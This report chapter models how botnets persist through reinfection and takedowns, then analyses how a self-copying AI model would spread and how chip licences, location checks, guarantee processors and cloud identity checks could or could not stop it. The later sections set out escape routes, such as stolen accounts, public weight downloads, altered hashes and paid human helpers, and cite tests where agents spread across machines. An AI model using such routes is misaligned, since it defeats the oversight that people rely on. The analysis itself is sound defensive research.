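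## Botnets: persistence by spreading again

An owner who finds an unwanted agent on a server can switch the server off, even if an enclave hides the agent's memory. This helps much less if the same program is running on a hundred thousand other machines, any of which can infect the server again. Criminals have long relied on such reinfection to maintain botnets, networks of hijacked devices that take orders from one operator. A botnet can lose most of its devices within days and still last for years, because it infects new devices, or reinfects old ones, as fast as it loses them.

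### Mirai and the reboot

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It infected routers, security cameras, video recorders and similar connected devices, at first by logging in with factory passwords that owners had never changed. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites stopped responding. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) found that the malware deleted its own file once it was running, so it existed only in memory and a reboot removed it.

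The botnet still grew, infecting about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours, with an early doubling time of about 75 minutes. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. Reboots were constantly removing infections, so new infections must have been replacing them about as fast. A newly exploited flaw in home routers pushed the total to 600,000 at the end of November, but it had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

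*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly rebooted devices were infected again. The researchers infected seven vulnerable devices with Mirai and rebooted them, which stopped the malware on all seven, although the inactive file remained in one device's permanent storage. They then reconnected the devices to the internet with their factory passwords unchanged, and repeated this three times for each device. Six became infected again, after average times that ranged from 1 minute 50 seconds for a router to 47 minutes for a storage unit. The seventh, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours because it refused all logins for half an hour after each wrong password.

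### A model of spreading and clearing

Epidemiologists have a simple model for infections that people can catch repeatedly, and it suits devices that lose an infection when they restart. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable devices that are infected. Then

change in *i* per day = *b i* (1 − *i*) − *c i*

The spreading rate *b* is the number of devices that one infected device would infect in a day if all the others were clean. As the infection spreads, more attempts reach already infected devices, which is why the formula includes 1 − *i*. The clearing rate *c* is the average number of times a day an infected device is cleaned, so a daily reboot gives *c* = 1.

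When few devices are infected, 1 − *i* is close to 1 and the infected share grows at a rate of about *b* − *c*. If *b* is smaller than *c*, the infection dies out. If *b* is larger, the infection grows until gains and losses balance, which happens when *b*(1 − *i*) = *c*, or *i* = 1 − *c*/*b*.

| Spreading rate *b* | Clearing rate *c* | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 (daily) | None |
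| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 14 | 1 | 93% |
| 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 24 (hourly) | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1/365 (yearly) | 99.5% |
| 14 | 1/365 | Over 99.9% |

Mirai's early growth gives a rough estimate of *b*. Infections doubled every 75 minutes, a growth rate of about 13 per day, so *b* would be about 14 with daily reboots. The true figure may be higher, because Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that the servers delivering the malware could not keep up at first. If most vulnerable devices elsewhere were already infected, the laboratory reinfections imply values from about 30 to nearly 800. One storage unit was reinfected after an average of 14 minutes 35 seconds, which corresponds to a *b* of about 100.

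At such speeds, rebooting more often hardly helps. At *b* = 100, owners would have to restart every device more than 100 times a day to end the infection by rebooting alone. But when an infection spreads slowly, the clearing rate decides the outcome. At *b* = 0.5, daily clearing ends the infection, while yearly clearing leaves nearly every device infected.

Secure boot can keep the clearing rate high. If it covers everything that starts automatically, for example through a signed, read-only system image, each reboot returns the device to approved software. It does not lower the spreading rate, because the approved software still has the same factory password or unpatched flaw.

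Only closing the entry point lowers *b*. If a patch reaches half of the vulnerable devices, each infected device infects half as many others, so *b* halves. To bring *b* from 14 to below 1, patches would have to reach about 93% of vulnerable devices.

### Fewer reinfections at home

The model treats all devices as equally exposed, and Mirai returned much less often in real homes than it would predict. Çetin and colleagues followed 97 customers whose European internet provider had told them about a Mirai infection and quarantined their connections. Only five showed signs of Mirai again in the following five months.

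Some of these customers had closed the entry point. Of 60 people across the study who remembered reading a notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device and 22 said they had changed a password. But the provider did not notify a control group of 43 infected customers, and 74% of them were also clean within 14 days and stayed clean for at least three more weeks. Reboots can explain why the infections disappeared but not why they did not return within the hour. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

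Some devices may have been exposed only briefly. About 37% of the infections in the control group disappeared within an hour, and the researchers suggest that a storage device might be infected with Mirai while its owner has it on a friend's network. If exposure varies that much, a minority of permanently exposed devices could keep a botnet going while most others are infected only once. The 5% figure also dates from 2017 and 2018, and Alrawi, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *The Circle Of Life*, suspect that reinfection has since become much more common, though they did not measure it.

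### Malware that survives a reboot

Alrawi and colleagues collected 166,772 samples of malware for connected devices during 2019, far more than anyone had studied before. They found several methods the malware used to survive a reboot but did not count how many samples used them. They concluded that a reboot would remove most, but not all, infections. In earlier tests of Linux malware, including malware for servers and desktop computers, about a fifth of samples tried to survive a reboot.

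Many connected devices keep their system files on storage that is read-only in normal use, which should make it hard for malware to persist. Some malware samples got around this, and others prolonged an infection by preventing the device from restarting itself after a fault. Alrawi and colleagues say some of the malware persists in firmware, but for these devices they use "firmware" to mean the whole operating system, so the finding is not evidence of implants beneath it. They recommend remote attestation as one way for manufacturers to confirm that a device is clean, but acknowledge that some manufacturers may find such protections too expensive.

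At Mirai's speed, surviving every reboot would raise the infected share in the model from about 93% to almost 100%. That is a small gain for the extra work of supporting dozens of different devices, which may be why much of this malware did not use persistence. Persistence is more useful when the operator wants to keep particular devices or the malware spreads slowly.

Some operators did build malware that survives a restart. In 2018 eWeek reported that Hide 'N Seek was the first botnet of connected devices known to do so. A researcher at the security company Bitdefender said that other device botnets fluctuated in size because they could not survive restarts. QSnatch, which infects network storage units, also survives them. Rodriguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022) found in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* that QSnatch stayed on devices longer than most other malware, and that owners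 often needed more than one notice before they removed it. Most of the owners they interviewed were technically skilled, so an average household might take longer to remove it.

VPNFilter, which infected home and office routers in 2018, combined both approaches. Its small first stage survived a reboot, but the spying tools it downloaded did not. The FBI took control of a web domain that the first stage used to find those tools, then advised owners around the world to reboot their routers. After a reboot, the first stage contacted the FBI's server for replacement tools, which showed investigators that the router was infected. To remove the first stage, owners had to reset the router to its factory settings.

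Cyclops Blink (2022) went further and survived normal firmware updates as well as reboots. British and American agencies attributed it to a Russian military intelligence group. Spies had mostly used this form of persistence on single targets, but Cyclops Blink used it across a whole line of WatchGuard firewalls. Removing it required a special procedure from the manufacturer.

Devices sold with malware already installed are the hardest to clean. BadBox 2.0, which became public in 2025, infected cheap Android devices such as TV boxes, partly through software installed before sale. In November 2026, a group of security companies and Japan's national police disrupted a similar botnet of more than 1.3 million Android devices in over 200 countries and territories. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the people behind it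 had built the backdoor deliberately, for profit.

Secure boot cannot help if the manufacturer, or somebody with access to its signing key, has put the backdoor in the approved software. Every reboot and factory reset then restores the malware. The owner has to replace the device or find clean firmware from another source, which may not exist for a $55 box.

### What takedowns changed

Most takedowns do not clean devices. They interrupt the operator's control, and the owners or their internet providers have to do the rest.

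| Botnet | What weakened or ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from 2008 | A patch, and control of the domains it used for instructions | Unpatched computers that kept infecting one another |
| Mirai, 2016–17 | Patched routers, and probably action by network operators | About 100,000 infected devices in February 2017, and new variants |
| VPNFilter, 2018 | FBI control of a domain, then reboots | The first stage, until a factory reset |
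| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Remote removal from the firewalls that relayed commands | Malware on the other firewalls, until their owners removed it |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, 2026 | Seizure of domains and virtual servers | Weaknesses in the devices themselves |
| Sality, 2026 | Disconnecting infected machines from one another, and seizure of domains | Malware on the machines |

The Windows worm Conficker shows that a program that spreads by itself may need little from its operator. Conficker appeared in November 2008, after Microsoft had patched the flaw that the worm first used. A coalition of companies and domain registries then kept its operators from sending it instructions through its web domains. Hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected years later, because their owners had not installed the patch and the worm could keep spreading without instructions.

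Mirai depended more on its operators' servers. An infected device reported each new victim to one server, and another program then installed the malware on the victim. Seizing an operator's servers should therefore have stopped that botnet from growing, and reboots would have gradually cleared the malware from its devices. But someone published Mirai's source code at the end of September 2016, and Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. If one group was taken down, the others could still infect its vulnerable devices.

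Patches and network operators seem to have done more. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack, which probably explains much of the fall from 600,000. One Colombian provider had 98.5% fewer infected devices in February 2017 than in the previous September. Antonakakis and colleagues take such steep falls as a sign that some providers intervened, although they do not say how. Even so, *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes Mirai as one of the dominant malware families years later. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links Mirai variants to a botnet that the FBI and Google took down in July.

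Quarantine is an unusually effective tool for internet providers. In a study by Çetin and colleagues, a provider limited infected customers to a few approved websites and showed them cleanup instructions. Within 14 days, 92% were clean. Half of the infections ended within 26 hours, compared with a median of 66 hours in the control group. Emails with the same instructions made no measurable difference. Quarantine also stops a device from infecting others while its owner works out what to do. But the provider pays for the support calls while most of the benefit goes to other people, and Çetin and colleagues doubt that many providers will adopt it.

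The largest operation of early 2026 targeted control servers. In March, according to Krebs on Security (2026), the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reports that hundreds of thousands of the devices were in the United States. Seizing servers can stop attacks within hours, but the devices remain just as easy to infect, and another operator can take them over.

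Some botnets have no central server to seize. One of these, Sality, had its infected machines pass instructions to one another. It lasted 23 years and infected more than 11 million devices. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, describes how the security company CrowdStrike shut it down at the end of August. Each infected machine kept a list of others to contact, and CrowdStrike manipulated those lists to cut the machines off from the network permanently. Police in several countries seized Sality's domains at the same time. By then the botnet had shrunk to just over 15,000 machines, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. The malware is still on those machines, and a non-profit, the Shadowserver Foundation, is helping internet providers find their owners.

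Authorities sometimes clean infected machines themselves. In November 2026 they removed Gootloader, malware linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers and seized the domains that spread it (Phillips, 2026, *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*). This is practical for a hundred servers, but cleaning millions of cameras and routers would require a reliable way to reach each device model without breaking it, and legal permission in many countries.

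### Worms that people build with AI

AI could make botnets worse without any model copying itself, by helping people write worms that spread faster. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the damage from worms that destroy or encrypt data. They argue that the main obstacle is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that gives high privileges and works without anyone clicking on anything. In the model above, such an exploit would raise *b* sharply, because almost every machine an infected computer contacted would be vulnerable.

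Past worms support Halstead and Righetti on this point. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most damaging, both appeared in 2017 within two months of a leak of exploits developed by the NSA. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours only because its makers had accidentally included a way to switch it off. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and they think worse versions of either could have caused around $100 billion.

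In one survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with good track records considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly triple that for a world without further AI progress. Estimated total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

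Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and they disagreed widely about how capable and willing different attackers were. Halstead and Righetti say the figures are useful only as orders of magnitude. The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was much better at developing exploits than earlier models. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative.

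The respondents also considered giving trusted defenders a four-month head start with a new model before its public release. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Their doubt is reasonable, because Microsoft took almost that long to revoke eleven old boot programs after ESET had told it exactly which ones they were. Each machine then still had to install the update.

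### How a self-spreading AI would differ

The GovAI estimates are for small programs that people write and release. A model that spread by copying itself would have to move far more data. Mirai's program was well under a megabyte, while the weights of Qwen3.6-27B, which spread across four rented machines in Palisade's test, are about 54 gigabytes.

Suppose each infected machine has a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Copying 54 gigabytes then takes six hours, so *b* can be at most 4, even if every attempt succeeds. Daily clearing would still leave up to 75% of the suitable machines infected. A one-terabyte model would take 4.6 days per copy, which limits *b* to about 0.2, so clearing every machine once every four days would end the infection. Real spreading rates would be lower, since each copy also has to find a suitable machine and break into it. Zhou and Freeman likewise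 expect small models on TV boxes to need days to double.

At these speeds the clearing rate starts to matter, and so does secure boot. A start-up process that reliably removes everything unapproved would do little against Mirai but could be decisive against a population that doubles every three days. Weights left on the disk would do no harm by themselves.

The upload limit does not apply if the new machine can fetch the weights from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did. The spread would then depend partly on a few large hosting services, which could block the file or watch for unusual downloads. An AI that had stolen a developer's secret weights would have to provide its own source for downloading them.

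Few devices can run a capable model at a useful speed. Most of the cameras and routers that Mirai infected could not have held even a small one, and slow hardware also slows each attempt to break into the next machine. The vulnerable machines are therefore mainly servers and computers with good graphics cards, which are fewer and often have owners who would notice the extra load.

The traffic is also easier to see. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most Mirai devices sent fewer than 250 bytes per second while searching for victims. At 250 bytes per second, sending 54 gigabytes would take almost seven years. A provider or company that would overlook a scanning camera might well notice a machine uploading at full speed for six hours.

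In other respects an AI would be harder to stop than a botnet. Police could look for Mirai's author and arrest a man suspected of the Deutsche Telekom attack, but if copies of a model run without an operator, there is nobody to arrest. If each copy has its own weights, there is also no central server to seize. Sality had no central server, but all its machines contacted one another using the same fixed rules, which CrowdStrike exploited. Copies of a capable model might agree on new rules once they noticed other copies disappearing.

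Patches may also have a less lasting effect. The original Mirai has no other way into a camera once the owner changes its password. The University of Toronto's worm chose a method for each machine and read new security advisories while it was spreading, so closing one entry point would lower *b* only until the worm found another. To keep *b* low, owners would have to fix flaws faster than the worm learned to use them.

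A worm that installs the model only on machines with GPUs, as the Toronto worm did, could spread almost as fast as an ordinary botnet. But those machines would act much like the central server, so responders would do better to look for them first than to clean devices in the order they find them.

A company's operators can clean all its machines at the same time, which no authority can do for the world's routers. The model assumes that devices are cleaned one by one, so infected neighbours can always reinfect a clean machine. If a company disconnects all its servers, re-images them and closes the entry point before it reconnects any, the infection cannot return from inside the company. This has to include every server. At Mirai's early pace, one missed machine would lead to 10,000 infected machines in about 17 hours if the others were still vulnerable.

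## Accelerators that refuse unapproved work

A company can re-image all its own servers at once, but not a stranger's server that is running a copy of its model. A careless or complicit owner may let the copy run for months. Several proposals would therefore build limits into the accelerator itself. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs already contain a trust root that checks their firmware, and in principle that firmware could prevent the GPU from running without a licence, outside a permitted country or as part of too large a cluster.

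Most of these ideas come from people concerned with export controls or treaties. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to know reliably where high-end AI chips are, so that smugglers cannot supply terrorists or small pariah states. A chip that enforces such a policy might also hinder an escaped model, but nobody designed it for that purpose.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What the chip or a server checks | What happens on failure |
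|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A signed file that allows one chip a set amount of use | The signature, the chip's identity and the use so far | The chip stops or slows down |
| Cluster limit | A signed list of chips that may work together | Whether a connecting chip is on the list | The fast link stays closed |
| Location check | A random number from a server at a known place | The chip's signature and the time it took to reply | Somebody investigates, or withholds the next licence |
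| Flexible guarantee | Signed rules that can change after sale | Whether the chip's work follows the rules | A supervising processor blocks the work |

### Licences and cluster limits

A licensed chip would work much like a prepaid electricity meter. Suppose each licence covers 1,000 hours of use. The owner sends the licensing authority the chip's serial number and a random number the chip has just generated. The authority signs a file containing both numbers and the allowance. The chip's trust root checks the signature with a public key stored in the hardware and confirms that both numbers match its own, so the owner cannot load the same licence twice or use it on another chip. The trust root then counts down the hours, and when none remain, the chip stops or slows drastically until it receives a new licence.

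*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which looks for technical ways to enforce a pause in AI development, calls this offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, because somebody can deliver the licence file on a memory stick. Counting hours of use is safer than setting an expiry date, since an owner could turn back an offline machine's clock. The counter must be in memory that keeps its value without power and that the owner cannot reset.

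A cluster limit, which the same work calls a "fixed set", would restrict which chips can work together. Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. Under a fixed set, each chip exchanges data at full speed only with the other members of its group. When two chips connect, each signs a random number from the other and looks up the other's key on its list. A chip not on the list gets no connection, or one too slow for training. People can still use a model that runs within the group, because questions and answers need very little bandwidth. The limit would weaken if developers found ways to train with much less communication between chips.

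### Measuring distance by delay

Nobody can rely on a chip to report its own coordinates, because the owner could feed it a false satellite signal. It is much harder to fake being close to something. A delay check is like attestation with a stopwatch: a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Since no signal travels faster than light,

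distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a signal that makes the round trip in 10 milliseconds has travelled at most 3,000 km, and the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, which would put the chip within 1,000 km, and the time it spends computing the signature would reduce that distance further. A careful verifier still uses 1,500 km, because the owner might have a faster radio link.

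A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because its owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. If a computer in Singapore secretly forwarded the question to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, the answer would take at least 25 milliseconds to return. A reply after 40 milliseconds is poor evidence that the chip is far away, since it might be next door on a congested network.

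A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 1,500 km of the server, but whether that is precise enough depends on where the server is. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds can't be on the mainland. Seoul is less than 400 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 300 km. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

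Someone who extracted the chip's private key could put it in an ordinary computer in the permitted country and answer correctly from there. The 2025 physical attacks on enclaves recovered similar keys from server processors. Protecting the key is therefore at least as important as accurate timing.

### A supervisor in a sealed box

A licence or a fixed set enforces one rule, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could enforce many, including rules that governments agree on years after the chips are bought. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the idea as a powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer.

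In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) call the second processor a guarantee processor. They consider both building it into new accelerators and adding it to existing ones. One option is to adapt the network controller, which carries an accelerator's data to other machines and so could block a transfer that breaks a rule. They also discuss encrypted clusters, in which chips encrypt their messages with keys that only approved members hold, so an outside chip cannot usefully join.

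Suppose a treaty caps the computation in any one training run. The guarantee processors would receive the signed cap, count the run's operations, and block further work once the count reached the cap. They could also produce a signed statement that the run had stayed below the cap, without disclosing the model or its training data. Other rules could cover the size of the dataset or the structure of the model.

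*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described these guarantees as conceptual in 2025. A modern accelerator performs more than a thousand trillion operations a second, too many for a small processor to check each one. A working version would have to rely on summaries, such as operation counts and samples of network traffic. Someone would also have to show that an owner could not make forbidden work produce normal-looking summaries.

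### Law, product and proposal

| Measure | Kind | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to AI chips | Law | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Agreed for the annual defence bill, not yet law |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | Product | Covers more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Licences, cluster limits and flexible guarantees | Proposals | Published designs that none of these measures requires |

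The Chip Security Act began with a more ambitious plan by US congressman Bill Foster, who told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. The bill he and other lawmakers introduced that May focused on location. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft excluded consumer hardware and small devices, and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. It also postponed any limits on a chip's performance until after a feasibility study.

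The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad, which could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections. Someone would have to tell the department if the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, or if there were signs of tampering. The passages that Rehman quotes do not require the chip to stop working.

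Rehman objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection, and that the deadlines are too long. If the bill became law this month in that form, the basic requirement could take until December 2027. The department would have until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take two more years to require them.

In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the measures needed and that the text of the package was due within days. At a hearing the same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott he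 believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, questioned whether location checks would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA representatives told him in technical discussions that they could implement the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. Supporters of the bill say prototypes already run on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar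 way to protect them from theft.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already does part of this. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. The service monitors the health of GPUs, checks their integrity, and lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the service, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. US officials can use the records in audits.

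More than 100,000 GPUs is a small share of the millions that NVIDIA has sold. The service also depends on customers agreeing to run it, which a smuggler would not do. When NVIDIA announced it, the company would not say whether the service could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The service can still help investigators, because a GPU that stops reporting gives them a reason to visit.

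### A runaway model on a permitted chip

Location checks, licences and cluster limits could all work as intended and still not stop an AI system that has copied its weights to a rented server in Finland with eight Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs are where they should be, so they pass the location check, and the cloud provider has valid licences for them. With about 180 gigabytes of memory each, the eight GPUs can hold a one-terabyte model without any fast link to another server, so a cluster limit has no effect.

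Licences would be more useful once somebody had found the model. If a data centre's owner refused to shut it down or could not be reached, the authority could decline to renew its licences. With 1,000-hour licences, the chips might run for almost six more weeks. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but make legitimate users more dependent on the authority. A hospital whose chips needed a new licence every day could lose its AI service because of one failure at the licensing office.

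A cluster limit could keep an escaped model from training a larger successor on hardware it had taken over. It would do much less to limit the number of copies, because a thousand copies, each on its own server, can coordinate through ordinary messages without fast links.

Only the flexible guarantees could, in principle, take account of which model is running. A guarantee processor might hash the weights as they load and refuse to run any model on a banned list. But anyone could change the hash by altering a single weight, with no noticeable effect on the model. A list of permitted models would be harder to get around, but somebody would have to approve every new version that a researcher or company produced. And if the runaway system used a popular open model, its weights would probably be on the permitted list.

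These limits would also take years to reach most of the world's hardware. Firmware updates could add some of them to existing accelerators if owners installed the updates, but older chips may lack a suitable trust root. Hendrycks and colleagues consider adding location features to firmware a well-defined technical task, but they list confirming that owners have retired obsolete chips among the much messier problems.

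Consumer graphics cards are a larger gap. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread across four servers in Palisade's demonstration, takes up about 14 gigabytes with each weight stored in four bits. It can therefore fit on a good gaming card, which the draft Chip Security Act did not cover. The draft also left out small devices, so it would have exempted the TV boxes that ran a model in Anthropic's tests.

### Checking the customer instead

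A cloud provider can control the rented server in Finland without any new hardware. It can check customers' identity documents and payment details, and refuse to rent GPUs to anyone who fails. It can also cut off a customer in seconds, whatever chip the customer is using.

| Where the model runs | Location check or licence on the chip | Identity check by a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| A server rented under a false name | Passes | May fail when the account is opened |
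| A server rented through a stolen account | Passes | Passes, unless the provider notices unusual use |
| A company's own server, after a break-in | Passes | Does not apply |
| Smuggled accelerators | May fail | Does not apply |
| A home computer with a gaming card | Probably exempt | Does not apply |

Identity checks are therefore the better defence against an AI that tries to open its own account, but they are weak against one that uses somebody else's. When agents enrolled an outside machine in Hugging Face's private network, they used one that an unrelated customer had rented, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. An AI could also pay a person to open an account, and that person might not know who the real user was.

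The new American rule on remote access gives providers a reason to learn more about their largest customers. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to access chips that they could not legally import. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

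The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. An escaped model that rented eight would be far below it. The rule also depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a provider could comply fully without learning whether a person or an AI agent was operating the account.

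The same rule formally withdrew most of a January 2025 rule that would have put export controls on some model weights. US officials had already said in May 2025 that they would not enforce the January rule.

Providers could adapt their identity checks to AI agents. They might require a named person to confirm any large new GPU rental by phone or video, and to confirm again if an account that had hosted a small website started running a large model. This would catch some stolen accounts, though convincing imitations of voices and faces make remote confirmation less reliable. The checks would work only if most providers adopted them, because an AI refused by one company could try another.

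### Keeping the limit in place

A limit built into an accelerator has to hold against the person who owns it. NVIDIA tried to build such a limit in 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards. It began selling cards designed to mine at about half speed, and said the card's hardware, firmware and driver checked one another to keep the limit in place. Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. By May 2022, widely available mining software ran at full speed on most of the restricted cards.

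The limiter had to recognise one kind of work and slow it without affecting games. A rule against certain AI models would face the same difficulty. The miners also had the cards in their homes and a strong financial reason to defeat the limit. Large cloud companies would be less likely to try to defeat one, because they have contracts with NVIDIA and much to lose from breaking the law. An escaped AI that controlled a server would have a motive to try, but it would need human help to get physical access to the chip.

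NVIDIA has objected to mandatory limits on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch in a chip would be a permanent flaw that attackers could exploit. He contrasted it with optional, owner-controlled software, such as a service for finding a lost phone. The objection is strong against any mechanism that can switch off chips remotely. An intruder who stole the signing key, or found a mistake in the checking code, might disable thousands of accelerators at once, including those that defenders were using to respond. The objection applies much less to a delay check, which needs only a signature from the chip and gives nobody the power to turn the chip off.

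Supporters of licences can reply that anyone who stole a manufacturer's signing key might already be able to disable its accelerators, because the chips accept firmware signed with that key. But a licensing authority would have to use its key all the time, which makes the key harder to protect than one that signs a few firmware releases a year. Chips with expiring licences also stop working if the authority doesn't renew them, whereas today's chips keep running.

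Whoever held the licensing key could decide which companies and countries could use advanced AI. A government might use it to punish a rival or extract money from an ally. In 2025 Chinese officials warned NVIDIA against tracking features and possible backdoors, and buyers with similar concerns may turn to other suppliers. The flexible guarantees are meant to allow joint control, in which no rule takes effect until several parties have signed it. If five governments held keys and any three could issue a licence, a thief would need three keys. No single government could cut anyone off, though three could by refusing to sign.

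The mechanisms differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the owner. A delay check reveals roughly where a chip is, which is usually enough for country-level export control, though a company may regard the location as a trade secret. A licence reveals how much the owner uses the chip. A guarantee processor could access the customer's data and the model itself. Its designers want it to reveal only whether the work followed the rules. To verify this, owners would need to inspect its code and confirm that their chips were running that code. Anyone who broke into the processor could spy on all the work passing through it, including weights that a developer had encrypted.
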